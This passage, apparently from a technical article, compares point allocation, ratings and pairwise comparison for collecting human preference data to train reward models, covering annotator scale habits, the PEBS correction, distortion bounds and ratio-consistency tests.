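Interpreting points as ratios fails when an annotator gives a response zero points. With a split of 60, 30, 10 and 0, the log of 10/0 is infinite, and cross-entropy training would keep lowering the last response's score indefinitely, by smaller and smaller amounts. Differences between points stay finite, but an annotator who gives zero to a useless response still cannot show that another response is even worse.

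Statisticians have long studied this problem under the name compositional data, which means parts of a fixed total, such as the minerals in a rock or the hours in a day. These are awkward to analyse because one part can grow only if another shrinks. In the 1980s John Aitchison proposed working with the logarithms of the parts' ratios. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) reports that this approach still dominates the field, which has grown recently through studies of time use and gut microbes. For the bread example, the log-ratios of A, B and C to D are 2.30, 1.79 and 1.10. These three numbers are enough to recover all four shares, and subtracting them gives the remaining gaps, such as A's lead over B of 2.30 − 1.79 = 0.51.

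Brown adapted this approach to questionnaires, including a method from geology for handling zeros. Researchers replace each zero with a value smaller than the smallest possible answer, then reduce the other answers by the same percentage so that the total and the ratios between those answers stay the same. With half a point as the replacement, answers of 60, 30, 10 and 0 become 59.7, 29.85, 9.95 and 0.5.

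The value that replaces a zero is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the largest gaps most. With half a point, the first response leads the last by 4.8. With a tenth of a point, it leads by 6.4. Brown tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.5, which brought the points closest to the same people's ratings. Developers could avoid the problem by requiring at least one point per response, as the annotation tool Potato allows and as Brown suggests for large budgets. This also distorts the data, but in a known way, because an annotator who would have given a response nothing has to give it 1%.

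Brown also ran one of the few direct comparisons of points and ratings. 317 psychology students described their own personalities using 60 statements, such as "I leave a mess in my room", in blocks of three. For each block, they first rated the statements on a five-step scale and then divided 15 points among them. The statistical model of personality fitted the points better than the ratings. On a common index of misfit, where anything under 0.06 counts as good, the values were 0.045 for points and 0.060 for ratings. But the ratings gave more reliable scores on all five traits. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For four of the traits, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 with points and from 0.87 to 0.90 with ratings. For openness to experience, it was 0.61 with points and 0.81 with ratings.

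Some of that gap may be arithmetic, since three ratings give three independent values and a three-way split gives only two. The students were also describing themselves, which is a different task from judging text. Brown assumed, without testing it, that they divided points by ratio. Still, the result suggests that fixing the total can remove information as well as add it.

### When annotators want different things

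The theorem about the hospital and the publisher concerns a single developer's preferences across prompts. Value can also be lost within a single prompt, as in the Pell Grant example, when a mild majority outvotes a minority with strong views. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, borrow the term "distortion" from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average value any model could give users and the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the value that was possible.

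In this set-up, each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how consistently users choose the response they value more. When β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time, while a user whose values for the two responses differ by only 0.1 chooses the one they value more 62% of the time.

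Suppose there are many possible responses. Of every 100 users, 20 get a value of 1 from response A and nothing from any other, and the remaining 80 get nothing from A and a value of 0.1 from each of the others. In a vote between A and any other response, A gets about 20 votes from the first group and 30 from the second, so the two responses tie. The other responses also tie with each other. The votes therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

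Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some population, however many users take part. When β is 5, the exact bound is 2.5. They attribute the loss to the curve of the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, a gap of 0.1 in value moves the probability of a choice 12 percentage points away from 50%, but a gap ten times as large moves it only 49 points. Strong preferences therefore count for too little when votes are added up. If people's reports rose in a straight line with value, the average report would reveal the average value.

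Dividing points could let users report how strongly they prefer a response. Suppose each user in the example divides 100 points between A and one other response, with the gap in points proportional to the gap in value. The 20 users who prefer A split the points 100–0, and the 80 who prefer the other response split them 45–55. On average, A gets 56 points and the other response gets 44, so A wins by 12 points, which matches the difference of 0.12 in average value.

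But this depends on points reflecting differences in value and on everyone using the same scale. If users instead divide points in proportion to value, the 80 give everything to the other response, because they value it at 0.1 and A at zero. A then loses by 20 to 80, which is much worse than the tie produced by voting. Dividing the budget among more responses is safer in this case. With ten responses on the screen, the 80 users spread their points over the other nine at about 11 each, and A comes first with an average of 20 against about 9.

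The larger set works because everyone's values now add up to nearly the same total, 1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Voting theorists often assume equal totals. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes values that sum to one for each voter as the typical convention. When the assumption is false, a fixed budget gives people who hardly care about the outcome as much weight as people who care a great deal. The points then don't measure how much people care, though one can defend equal weight as fair on the principle of one person, one vote.

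These results give only limited support for points, because they describe the worst case, with populations built to be difficult, and because part of the loss comes from the training method rather than the format. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard RLHF has a worst-case loss of roughly β, about twice the unavoidable minimum. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a tighter upper limit for this case, lowering it from 6.4 to 5.1 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues show that with the penalty, the loss can grow exponentially in β, because the reward model fits the pairs that annotators compare often at the expense of rarer pairs that may matter more for the final model. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on win probabilities without first converting them into scores, reaches the minimum of about β/2 from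 the same pairwise data.

Developers could also learn more from pairwise comparisons by asking each annotator to make more of them. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a group of indifferent annotators from a group divided between strong opposing views. Points would distinguish them, because indifferent annotators would split their points 50–50, while the divided group would give 100–0 or 0–100. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of views, provided that preferences have a fairly simple structure.

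Even a small amount of cardinal feedback may also help a lot. For the problem of matching n people to n items, *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) reports that methods without randomness have a worst-case loss of order n² when people only rank the items, and that asking each person for two values can reduce this to order √n. If something similar holds for model responses, a developer might need to collect points for only a small part of the data.

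### Duplicate responses

Dividing a budget over a larger set of responses has a weakness that dividing it over a pair does not. Suppose an annotator finds a concise answer and a long answer equally good and gives them 50 points each. The developer then adds a third response, a light paraphrase of the long one. The annotator may still give the long answer half the points but split them between its two versions, giving 50, 25 and 25. The concise answer now has twice the points of either long one, though the annotator's opinion hasn't changed. Under the ratio reading, the reward model learns a gap of log 2, or 0.69, the same gap as if the concise answer had won 67% of its comparisons with either long one.

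Another annotator might treat the points as marks for quality and give 33 to each option, which does no harm. The softmax assumes that the comparison between two options does not depend on the other options available, as Collewet and Koster explain for models of this family.

Near-duplicates are common because a language model asked for several responses to one prompt tends to repeat itself in slightly different words. The effect would then penalize whichever answer the model gives most often, regardless of its quality. Adding up the points of near-duplicates before training would correct the first annotator's split, but it would turn the second annotator's 33, 33 and 33 into a 2 to 1 preference for the long answer. It seems better to remove duplicates before annotators see them and to tell annotators what to do with any that remain.

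Pairwise comparison has a similar problem. When a reward model can give each response any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate, which depends on the other responses in the comparison set. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. A averages 60% and B averages 57.5%, so A ranks first. If a copy of C is added, A still averages 60%, but B rises to 63% and ranks first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. In a test with language models as annotators, near-duplicates affected the weighted version much less.

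That repair is possible because the copy of C doesn't change the annotators' choices between A and B, so the developer can reweight those choices later. When annotators divide points across a set, however, the copy can change the answers they give.

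## The case for rating each response, and how personal rating habits distort it

Near-duplicate responses distort ratings less than they distort constant-sum allocations. An annotator who rates a concise answer and a long one 80 out of 100 can also give 80 to a paraphrase of the long one, because the three don't share a fixed budget of points. The weakness of ratings is that they depend on how each annotator uses the scale.

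### What only a rating can record

Suppose an annotator rates four answers about drug interactions 20, 15, 10 and 5 out of 100, and four answers about bread 80, 60, 40 and 20. If the annotator instead divides 100 points within each set in proportion to these ratings, both sets get 40, 30, 20 and 10. The pairwise comparisons are also identical, so only the ratings show that all the drug answers are bad.

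How much the absolute level of a score matters depends on how the developer uses it. It hardly matters in reinforcement learning, where only the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt count. It does matter when deciding whether any of the answers is good enough to show a user, or whether a new model's medical advice is good and not merely better than the old model's. Safety also requires an absolute judgment, because knowing that one response is more harmful than another doesn't establish that either is safe. PluriHarms, one of the datasets that *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses to study rating habits, contains harmfulness ratings from 0 to 100, collected from 100 annotators across 150 prompts.

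Ratings also partly meet Whitfill and Slocum's requirement of a common unit across prompts. An annotator might rate a dangerous drug dose 5 and the correct dose 95, then rate a history answer 85 if it misspells a name and 95 if it doesn't. The improvement to the medical answer is worth 90 points and the improvement to the history answer 10, without the annotator having to divide one budget across both prompts. But because the scale is bounded, a completely wrong answer about bread may also get a 5, and correcting it then looks as valuable as correcting the dose. To avoid this, the instructions would have to tell annotators to rate by consequences, and annotators would have to follow them.

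Another advantage is that annotators can rate several qualities separately. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, they score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can decide later how much each quality should count, and change the weights for a different product without collecting new ratings. Pairwise comparison can cover five qualities too, but comparing every pair among ten responses on each quality would take 225 judgments, while rating the responses would take 50.

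Because of the halo effect, though, five ratings may contain less information than five independent ratings would. *The Dimensionality of Customer Satisfaction Survey Responses and Implications for Driver Analysis* gives the effect as one possible reason why people's answers to separate questions are correlated in surveys about hospitals, an academic programme, smartphones and theme parks.

### Offset and slope

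A simple model of rating habits is

score = slope × quality + offset + noise

The offset is how high an annotator scores in general, and the slope is how far apart the annotator spreads the scores. Take two invented annotators, Ana and Ben, who agree completely about the four bread answers. Ana has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. Ben has a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 45, so he rarely gives a low score. Leaving out noise, they rate the answers like this:

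| Response | Quality | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| B (long) | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| C (vague) | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| D (mostly wrong) | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If Ana rates only C and Ben rates only D, the mostly wrong answer scores 10 points higher than the vague one. A reward model trained on the raw numbers would learn this mistaken ranking.

Subtracting one of an annotator's ratings from another removes the offset, because it is the same in both:

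score of A − score of D = slope × (quality of A − quality of D) + difference in noise

Subtraction doesn't remove the slope, so Ana's gap is 70 points and Ben's is 35. It also doubles the variance of the noise if the errors in the two ratings are independent.

A fixed total can do the same job. If annotators set their points by how far each response is above or below the average of the set, then

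points = slope × (quality − average quality) + 100 / number of responses

and the offset has gone, because an annotator who adds something to every response must take it off again to reach 100. The slope is still there. Imagine that two annotators rank four responses identically, but one divides the points 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the other 70, 20, 8 and 2. Neither is more generous overall, but the gap between best and worst is 30 points for one and 68 for the other. If the developer averages them, the person with the wider spread supplies 34 of the resulting 49-point gap.

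A steeper slope can't fully explain the difference, because it would stretch every gap by the same factor. Here the gap at the top grows from 10 points to 50, while the gap at the bottom shrinks from 10 to 6. One allocation isn't enough to tell whether the second annotator really thinks the best response stands out or uses points differently.

The offset can also distort allocations with a fixed total. Suppose annotators first score each response in their heads and then scale the scores to add up to 100. Ana's scores of 80, 70, 40 and 10 become 40, 35, 20 and 5. A more generous annotator with the same slope, who adds 20 to every score, starts from 100, 90, 60 and 30 and ends up with about 36, 32, 21 and 11. This second allocation is flatter, giving A about 3.3 times as many points as D, whereas Ana gives it eight times as many.

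| Format | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Remains | Remains |
| Difference between two ratings by one annotator | Cancels | Remains |
| Graded comparison | Cancels | Remains, in how readily someone says "much better" |
| Constant-sum allocation | Cancels if annotators work from differences, but flattens the points if they rescale scores | Remains |
| Pairwise comparison | Cancels | Disappears from each choice, but can affect how consistently someone chooses |

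### Differences in consistency

Any positive slope gives the same winner, so Ana and Ben make identical choices as long as neither makes mistakes. When their judgments are noisy, the slope can affect their choices. If Ben's judgments are as noisy as Ana's but his scores are half as far apart, the noise will reverse his preference more often. If his noise is also half as large, he will be as consistent as she is. Pairwise comparison therefore removes the effect of using a narrower range of the scale, but not differences in how clearly people distinguish the responses.

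Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build these differences into the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the gap between two scores by a number c for the annotator's consistency:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (rA − rB)))

With a gap of 1, an annotator whose c is 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one whose c is 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time. An annotator whose c is zero chooses at random, and one whose c is negative tends to pick the worse response.

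Ignoring c distorts the gaps that pairwise training is supposed to recover. Suppose half the annotators have a c of 2 and half have a c of 0.5. Together they choose A 75% of the time when the gap is 1, and 91% of the time when it is 3. Standard Bradley-Terry training would estimate these gaps as 1.1 and 2.3, making the second about twice as large as the first instead of three times as large.

Estimating c is hard because it appears only multiplied by the gap, so doubling everyone's consistency and halving all the gaps leaves every probability unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun address this by fixing part of the formula for c in advance. They then improve the scores and c in turn, holding one fixed while improving the other. They calculate c from what the developer knows about an annotator, such as age or gender, rather than estimating it separately for each person. This needs less data, but it works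 only if those characteristics predict consistency.

### Correcting each annotator's ratings

Supporters of ratings can reply that a developer who knows an annotator's offset and slope can correct for both. Raj's method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), does this without retraining the reward model. Its main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with various language models and rated the responses from 0 to 100. Each participant has a permanent identifier, so a researcher can group the ratings by person.

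Raj first trained a single reward model on 26,876 preference pairs pooled from the participants. The next step was to fit, for each person, the straight line that best converted the reward model's scores into that person's ratings. The height of the line gives the offset and its steepness the slope. But some of the 1,394 participants in this part of the study had only six ratings, and a line through six noisy points can be badly wrong. PEBS therefore pulls each person's estimates towards the average:

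corrected estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between people and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate, which shrinks as that person rates more responses. For the offset in PRISM, τ² was 115.7, so people typically differed from the average by about 11 points. V was roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose someone's ratings run 20 points above average. With six ratings, ω is 0.56 and the person's estimated offset is 11 points above average. With 60 ratings, ω is 0.93 and the estimated offset is 18.5 points.

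The test was to predict ratings not used in the fitting. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss but counts large misses more heavily.

| How the reward model's scores become predicted ratings | Error, out of 100 | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
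| Separate lines pulled towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The correction improves predictions modestly. Corrected predictions still typically miss by 23 points, so offset and slope account for only a small part of what makes these ratings hard to predict. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of scattered ratings, the gain fell to 5.9%, while another method that groups participants into learned types gained 8.1%. PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat a single line for everyone, and with around three it does worse. The correction made predictions worse for 28% of participants.

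Participants' backgrounds were a poor substitute for their own ratings in estimating these habits. Of age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, only gender had a statistically reliable link with either habit, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Background may also be a poor predictor of consistency, although consistency is distinct from rating habits.

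PEBS left pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predicted scores put the preferred response first, unchanged at 0.6834. It adjusts the reward model's scores with a line for each person, and any line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order. For example, if the reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 2, a person with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 gets predicted ratings of 60 and 70, and a person with a slope of 5 and an offset of 80 gets 85 and 90. (One participant's corrected slope was slightly negative, but it didn't change the measured accuracy.) For the same reason, the correction can't change which of several responses to a prompt ranks first, so it doesn't affect best-of-N sampling.

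### How much of the gain comes from the offset

Raj also tested the corrections separately. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, only the slope by 0.74%, and both by 8.58%. So most of the benefit came from knowing how generously each person rated. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses. If someone usually gives about 80, 80 is a decent guess for their next rating, whatever the response.

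This weakens PEBS as an argument for ratings. Subtraction removes the offset without a model, a permanent identifier or a minimum number of ratings per person. Raj's reward model had learned from preference pairs, so the offsets never entered its training. The experiment shows that anyone who wants to predict ratings should allow for personal habits, but it didn't compare a reward model trained on corrected ratings with one trained on comparisons, so it doesn't show that corrected ratings are better training data.

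The slope is the more relevant habit for graded comparisons and constant-sum allocation because those formats don't remove it. It mattered little in PRISM. In PluriHarms, however, correcting both habits cut the error by 9.7%, while correcting either one alone made predictions worse, so the PRISM result may be particular to that dataset.

Raj also tested PEBS on MultiPref, a dataset of graded comparisons with answers on a five-step scale. A formula had predicted the benefit of PEBS to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of ratings, but on MultiPref it predicted a gain of 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the error to statistical assumptions that don't suit answers in a few ordered steps. Another possibility is that comparison had already removed most of what PEBS corrects, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

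Correction can still matter for training methods that use the size of the gap between two scores. On held-out pairs, the average Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, though it hardly changed for the typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of participants with unusual offsets. However, the offset cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so the slope should be responsible. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. Raj also relabeled preference pairs using corrected scores and trained new models on them. Because their training data are different, these models can rank responses differently. Accuracy on people who were not in the training data rose by 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another.

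Results were mixed across base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried. A harder test used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. After training on coherence ratings, PEBS reduced the error in predicted coherence by 42% with Phi-3 but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. It appeared to help with Mistral-Small, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. After training on verbosity ratings instead, predictions of coherence improved by about 42% for all four models, but predictions of verbosity got worse. These failures involve differences between qualities, not between people, so they are weak evidence about whether the method can correct for an annotator's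 habits. They show, however, that a correction fitted on top of a bad reward model can make predictions much worse.

### Telling a habit from an opinion

Survey researchers faced the same problem long before RLHF. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, studied customers who kept to the middle or one end of a rating scale. According to *Customer Satisfaction Data*, the bayesm software package's page about the survey, 1,811 people rated a Yellow Pages advertising product from 1 to 10 on ten questions, including its pricing and its reach. Generous people give high marks to both, so pricing and reach can look related even if opinions about them are not. Rossi and colleagues corrected for this by estimating an offset and a slope for each customer. The correction changed the correlations a great deal, and the corrected ratings matched actual purchases more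 closely than the originals. Similarly, when annotators score helpfulness and correctness separately, a mixture of generous and harsh annotators can make the two qualities seem more closely linked than they are.

The purchases are good evidence that the correction removed something irrelevant, but a person who rates everything highly may simply be satisfied. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) object that methods like this one confuse rating habits with real differences of opinion, because they infer the habits from the same answers they are meant to correct. PEBS is open to a similar objection. PRISM participants had their own conversations, and PEBS relies on the reward model to account for the quality of the responses each person saw. If the reward model undervalues the kind of response one participant tends to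 get, PEBS will attribute that participant's deserved high ratings to generosity.

The well-being study addressed this by asking questions with the same correct answer for everyone. On Mechanical Turk, 3,358 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate items such as the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and short descriptions of life situations. Because everyone judged the same items, systematic differences in the answers had to come from how people used the scale or how they saw or imagined the items. The standard deviation of the offset was 7.9 points, and 95% of slopes lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so one person might spread the same opinions four times as widely as another. Straight lines described the differences well, which supports the simple model of offset and slope.

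It is easier to estimate the rating habits of a group than to correct one person's ratings. Even with 18 calibration questions, the average standard error of a person's slope was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimated slopes was 0.38. Correction divides by the estimated slope, which can greatly magnify errors. If someone's estimated slope is 0.1, a rating 5 points above the centre of the scale becomes 50 points above it. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and correlations, not individual answers. A reward model is trained on individual answers, so it makes sense for a method like PEBS to pull uncertain estimates towards the average.

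Rating habits also change over time and vary by topic. When people answered again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in slopes had persisted, but only about half of the variation in offsets had. Only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use applied across all kinds of question, so how an annotator rates circles is an imperfect guide to how they rate poems. Kaiser (2026), commenting on the study, adds that even if everyone used the scale identically, equal steps on it might not correspond to equal steps in whatever the answers reflect.

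The natural way to calibrate ratings of model responses is to have every annotator rate the same response. PluriHarms is close to this design, since its 15,000 ratings are enough for all 100 annotators to have judged all 150 prompts. But the quality of a joke, unlike the darkness of a circle, has no answer that annotators should share. Responses with plain factual errors would be safer for calibration, but they would reveal rating habits on only one kind of material.

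### Using scores without correcting them

Even if correction is unreliable, keeping only the order of each annotator's scores throws away usable information. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this for arbitrary rating habits in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming only that each reviewer gives a better item a higher score. One reviewer's scale may be stretched or bent in any way relative to another's.

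Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, with each reviewer randomly assigned one item to score. The rankings are empty, since nobody has seen both items, and a rule based on them can only guess. Picking the item with the higher score is no better if one reviewer is always more generous than the other. The solution is to pick the item with the higher score most of the time, with a probability that rises with the gap:

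probability of picking the higher score = (1 + w) / 2, where, for example, w = gap / (1 + gap)

Suppose the better item is worth 0.8 and the worse one 0.3. A strict reviewer reports these values accurately, and a lenient reviewer adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, a gap of 1.5, and the rule picks correctly 80% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, it scores 1.3 against 0.8 for the better one. The gap is then only 0.5, and the rule still picks correctly 33% of the time. The average is 57%, against 50% for guessing. The difference in quality widens the gap when the lenient reviewer gets the better item and narrows it when they get the worse one, so a wide gap is stronger evidence than a narrow one that the higher-scoring item is better.

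Wang and Shah prove that this rule beats guessing for any pair of rating habits, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee the same. They extend the result to ranking many items, showing that if every true order is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores is more likely to recover the whole order than any method that uses only rankings.

The gain can be small, and the rule can do worse than trusting the higher score. In a simulation with one lenient reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers used the scale accurately, it made about 25% fewer, but trusting the higher score would have made none. The main proofs also assume that reviewers always score the better item higher. According to the paper, this may fail in quick online tasks, where people's scores and rankings can disagree. The rule was intended for slower work, such as reviewing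 scientific papers. Annotation of model responses can resemble either, depending on how much time the developer pays for.

Correcting for reviewers' scoring habits has a poor record even in scientific reviewing. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who helped run a large machine learning conference in 2012 and found "reviewer normalization" to be "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah think such corrections generally suffer from small samples, because each reviewer scores few papers. A company whose annotators each rate thousands of responses can estimate their habits far more accurately. When a product collects one or two ratings from each user, too few to estimate habits, it is safer to show the user two responses and ask which is better.

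## Whether the points people give can be read as ratios

An annotator who splits 100 points 80–20 between two responses might mean that one is four times as good as the other, that it is 60 points better on some private scale, or only that it is a lot better. Telling annotators to make the points match the ratio doesn't ensure that they will. In the bread example, it mattered a lot whether training used the ratios between points or the differences, and there was no mathematical reason to prefer either. People's behaviour might provide a reason, because each reading predicts how someone who has split points for two pairs will split them for a third.

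### A test with three items

Hauser and Shugan turned this idea into a test in *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference*. A person divides points within three pairs: A and B, B and C, and A and C. Write aAB for the points that A gets against B. If the points are ratios, multiplying around the loop gives

(aAB / aBA) × (aBC / aCB) × (aCA / aAC) = 1

because A's ratio to B times B's ratio to C has to equal A's ratio to C. If the points are differences, adding around the loop gives

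(aAB − aBA) + (aBC − aCB) + (aCA − aAC) = 0

Suppose someone splits 100 points 60–40 between A and B, and 60–40 between B and C. If we read the points as ratios, A is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much as C, which implies a 69–31 split. If we read them as differences, A leads C by 20 + 20 = 40 points, which implies a 70–30 split. People don't divide points precisely enough to distinguish these two predictions. But if both splits are 80–20, the ratios imply a 94–6 split between A and C (4 × 4 = 16), while the differences add up to a lead of 120 points, which is impossible with a budget of 100.

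| Split of A–B and of B–C | A–C if points are ratios | A–C if points are differences |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 69–31 | 70–30 |
| 70–30 | 84–16 | 90–10 |
| 75–25 | 90–10 | 100–0 |
| 80–20 | 94–6 | Impossible |

When most constant-sum splits are close, reading the points as differences or as ratios gives a developer nearly the same training targets. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.20 for a 55–45 split and 0.41 for 60–40, so doubling the gap roughly doubles the logarithm. The two readings diverge for lopsided splits. Going from 80–20 to 90–10 widens the gap by a third but raises the logarithm from 1.39 to 2.20, an increase of 58%.

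The table also shows that the test is informative only on lopsided pairs. If a developer runs it on responses of similar quality, both readings will pass.

Even when the test clearly shows which rule the numbers follow, it can't show how the person arrived at them. Someone who thinks in differences may notice the points running out and settle for 95–5, which looks like the answer of someone who thinks in ratios.

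### What 41 managers did with their points

Hauser and Shugan, who warned against dividing points among many items at once, tried the test on 41 managers, who each judged 16 constant-sum pairs in a study of new telecommunications devices. Real answers contain errors, so the researchers used statistical tests instead of requiring the products to equal exactly 1 or the sums exactly 0.

The points of 34 managers (83%) were at least consistent about order. Of these, 18 (44% of all the managers) fitted the difference reading, 7 (17%) fitted the ratio reading, and the other 9 gave points that could be read only as an order. The points of the remaining 7 managers couldn't reliably be read even as an order.

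The researchers also checked how well each reading predicted which product a manager would put first. They predicted 57% of first choices using only the order of the points, 72% using differences, and 74% using ratios. The sizes of the splits therefore contained useful information that the order alone did not. But it hardly mattered whether the researchers read the sizes as differences or ratios, since 2 percentage points is about one manager. The ratio reading fitted only 17% of the managers. It probably still predicted well because many of the splits may have been moderate, where the readings nearly agree, and because predicting a first choice requires only the right item at the top. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps, so it would be a harsher test.

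These percentages are rough because the sample was small. By a standard calculation, 7 people out of 41 is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 31%, and 18 out of 41 with about 30% to 59%. The instructions also deliberately left the managers to decide what the points meant, so the low figure for ratios doesn't show that people can't produce ratios when asked. It does suggest that if a developer doesn't define the points, annotators will give them different meanings, and any single loss function will be wrong for some annotators.

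Testing each annotator, then fitting differences to those who pass as difference users and ratios to the rest, can bias the scores. *On Statistical Testing for Intransitivity in Multiattribute Consumer Preference Surveys* (du Preez, 1994) showed that tests of this sort, as used in one of the more popular methods for measuring intensity of preference, often bias the analysis that follows. This could happen because the same errors affect both the test and the scores. Suppose an annotator who thinks in ratios splits points 75–25 between A and B, and again between B and C. The split between A and C should be 90–10, but the annotator carelessly makes it 98–2. That is closer to the 100–0 predicted by differences, so the test classes the annotator as a difference user, and the careless answer also affects the scores. Testing annotators on one batch of judgments and fitting scores to another would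 at least avoid using the same mistake twice.

### Points checked against known quantities

There is no known correct value for how strongly a manager prefers one telephone to another, so Orme asked about quantities with known values, the populations of nine European countries. The study compared a 10-point rating scale, a 100-point constant-sum allocation over all nine countries, and best-worst scaling, in which a person picks the best and worst items in each of several small sets.

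In best-worst scaling, an annotator who picks A as the best of the four bread answers and D as the worst settles five of the six pairs with two picks: A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. A standard statistical model then converts the picks from many overlapping sets into scores.

Orme recruited 350 people on Mechanical Turk and first showed them the populations of the nine countries. After a few distracting questions about travel, they did all three exercises in random order. The best-worst exercise had seven sets of four countries, and people picked the most and least populous country in each.

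Averaged over everyone, best-worst scaling put the nine countries in perfect order and the other two formats came close. The formats differed more when Orme checked whether each person's scores were higher on average for the three largest countries than for the middle three, and higher for the middle three than for the smallest three. Ratings passed for 65% of people and constant-sum allocations for 62%. Best-worst scores passed for 80% when a statistical method used everyone else's answers to help fill in each person's scores, and for 72% when Orme used only the person's own answers.

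This is a reason to doubt ratios read from one annotator's points. Nearly four in ten people failed to put three broad groups of countries in order, minutes after seeing the figures, and points that get the order wrong can't give the right ratios. Carelessness or poor memory can't explain all the errors, because the same people did better with best-worst scaling.

The study is less convincing as a case for best-worst scaling itself. Orme is president of Sawtooth Software, which sells software for the method. The comparison also gave best-worst scaling more data, since each country appeared in at least three best-worst sets but got only one rating and one allocation of points. Orme reports that best-worst scaling generally takes about three times as long as ratings. Averaging three rounds of point allocation might have closed some of the gap.

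As Orme acknowledges, recalling a fact also differs psychologically from expressing a preference. In one respect, populations should be unusually easy to compare using points, because a population has a true zero, whereas it is unclear what zero quality would mean for a poem. Germany's 82 million people are therefore 1.8 times Spain's 46 million in a literal sense.

### Ratios derived from choices

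Orme wanted to refute the claim that best-worst answers reveal only the order of items. He used Thurstone's argument that how often people contradict themselves indicates how far apart the items are in their preferences. Orme simulated 750 respondents who valued nine items at unevenly spaced levels and made errors at a typical human rate. The gaps between the scores estimated from their picks closely matched the gaps in the simulation.

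The demonstration is somewhat circular, because the simulated respondents made the same kind of errors that the estimation method assumes. It shows that choices can reveal how far apart items are if people err in that way. The real respondents' answers provide a modest check. France and the UK have almost the same population (65.23 million and 65.11 million), with Germany well above them and Spain well below. Their best-worst scores were also close together, with wide gaps on either side, which a ranking alone could not have shown.

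In *Probabilistic Choice Models for Psychological Scaling*, Wickelmaier and Schmid list as one advantage of plain paired choices that researchers can derive ratio-scale measures from them with a suitable model. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a response chosen over another 80% of the time gets four times the other's value. Paired choices would then give the same 4-to-1 ratio as an 80–20 split of points, without asking annotators to allocate points.

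But this is a ratio of odds, and it doesn't have to match any ratio in the things people are judging. Suppose people pick Germany over Spain as the country with the larger population 90% of the time. The model gives Germany nine times Spain's value. If they pay more attention and get it right 99% of the time, Germany gets 99 times Spain's value, though the correct ratio is still 1.8. Orme found that the best-worst scores had larger ratios between countries than the points or the ratings did, and noted that the size of this effect depends on how many errors people make. Market researchers usually welcome larger ratios because they make it easier to tell items apart, but when people are judging populations, the ratios can be too large.

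David Senn and Myron Manley compared scales from paired comparisons with scales from constant-sum judgments in 1966. Agreement between the methods is evidence that both measure the same preferences, but it doesn't show that "four times" means the same thing in each.

### Weights, brightness and a consistent error

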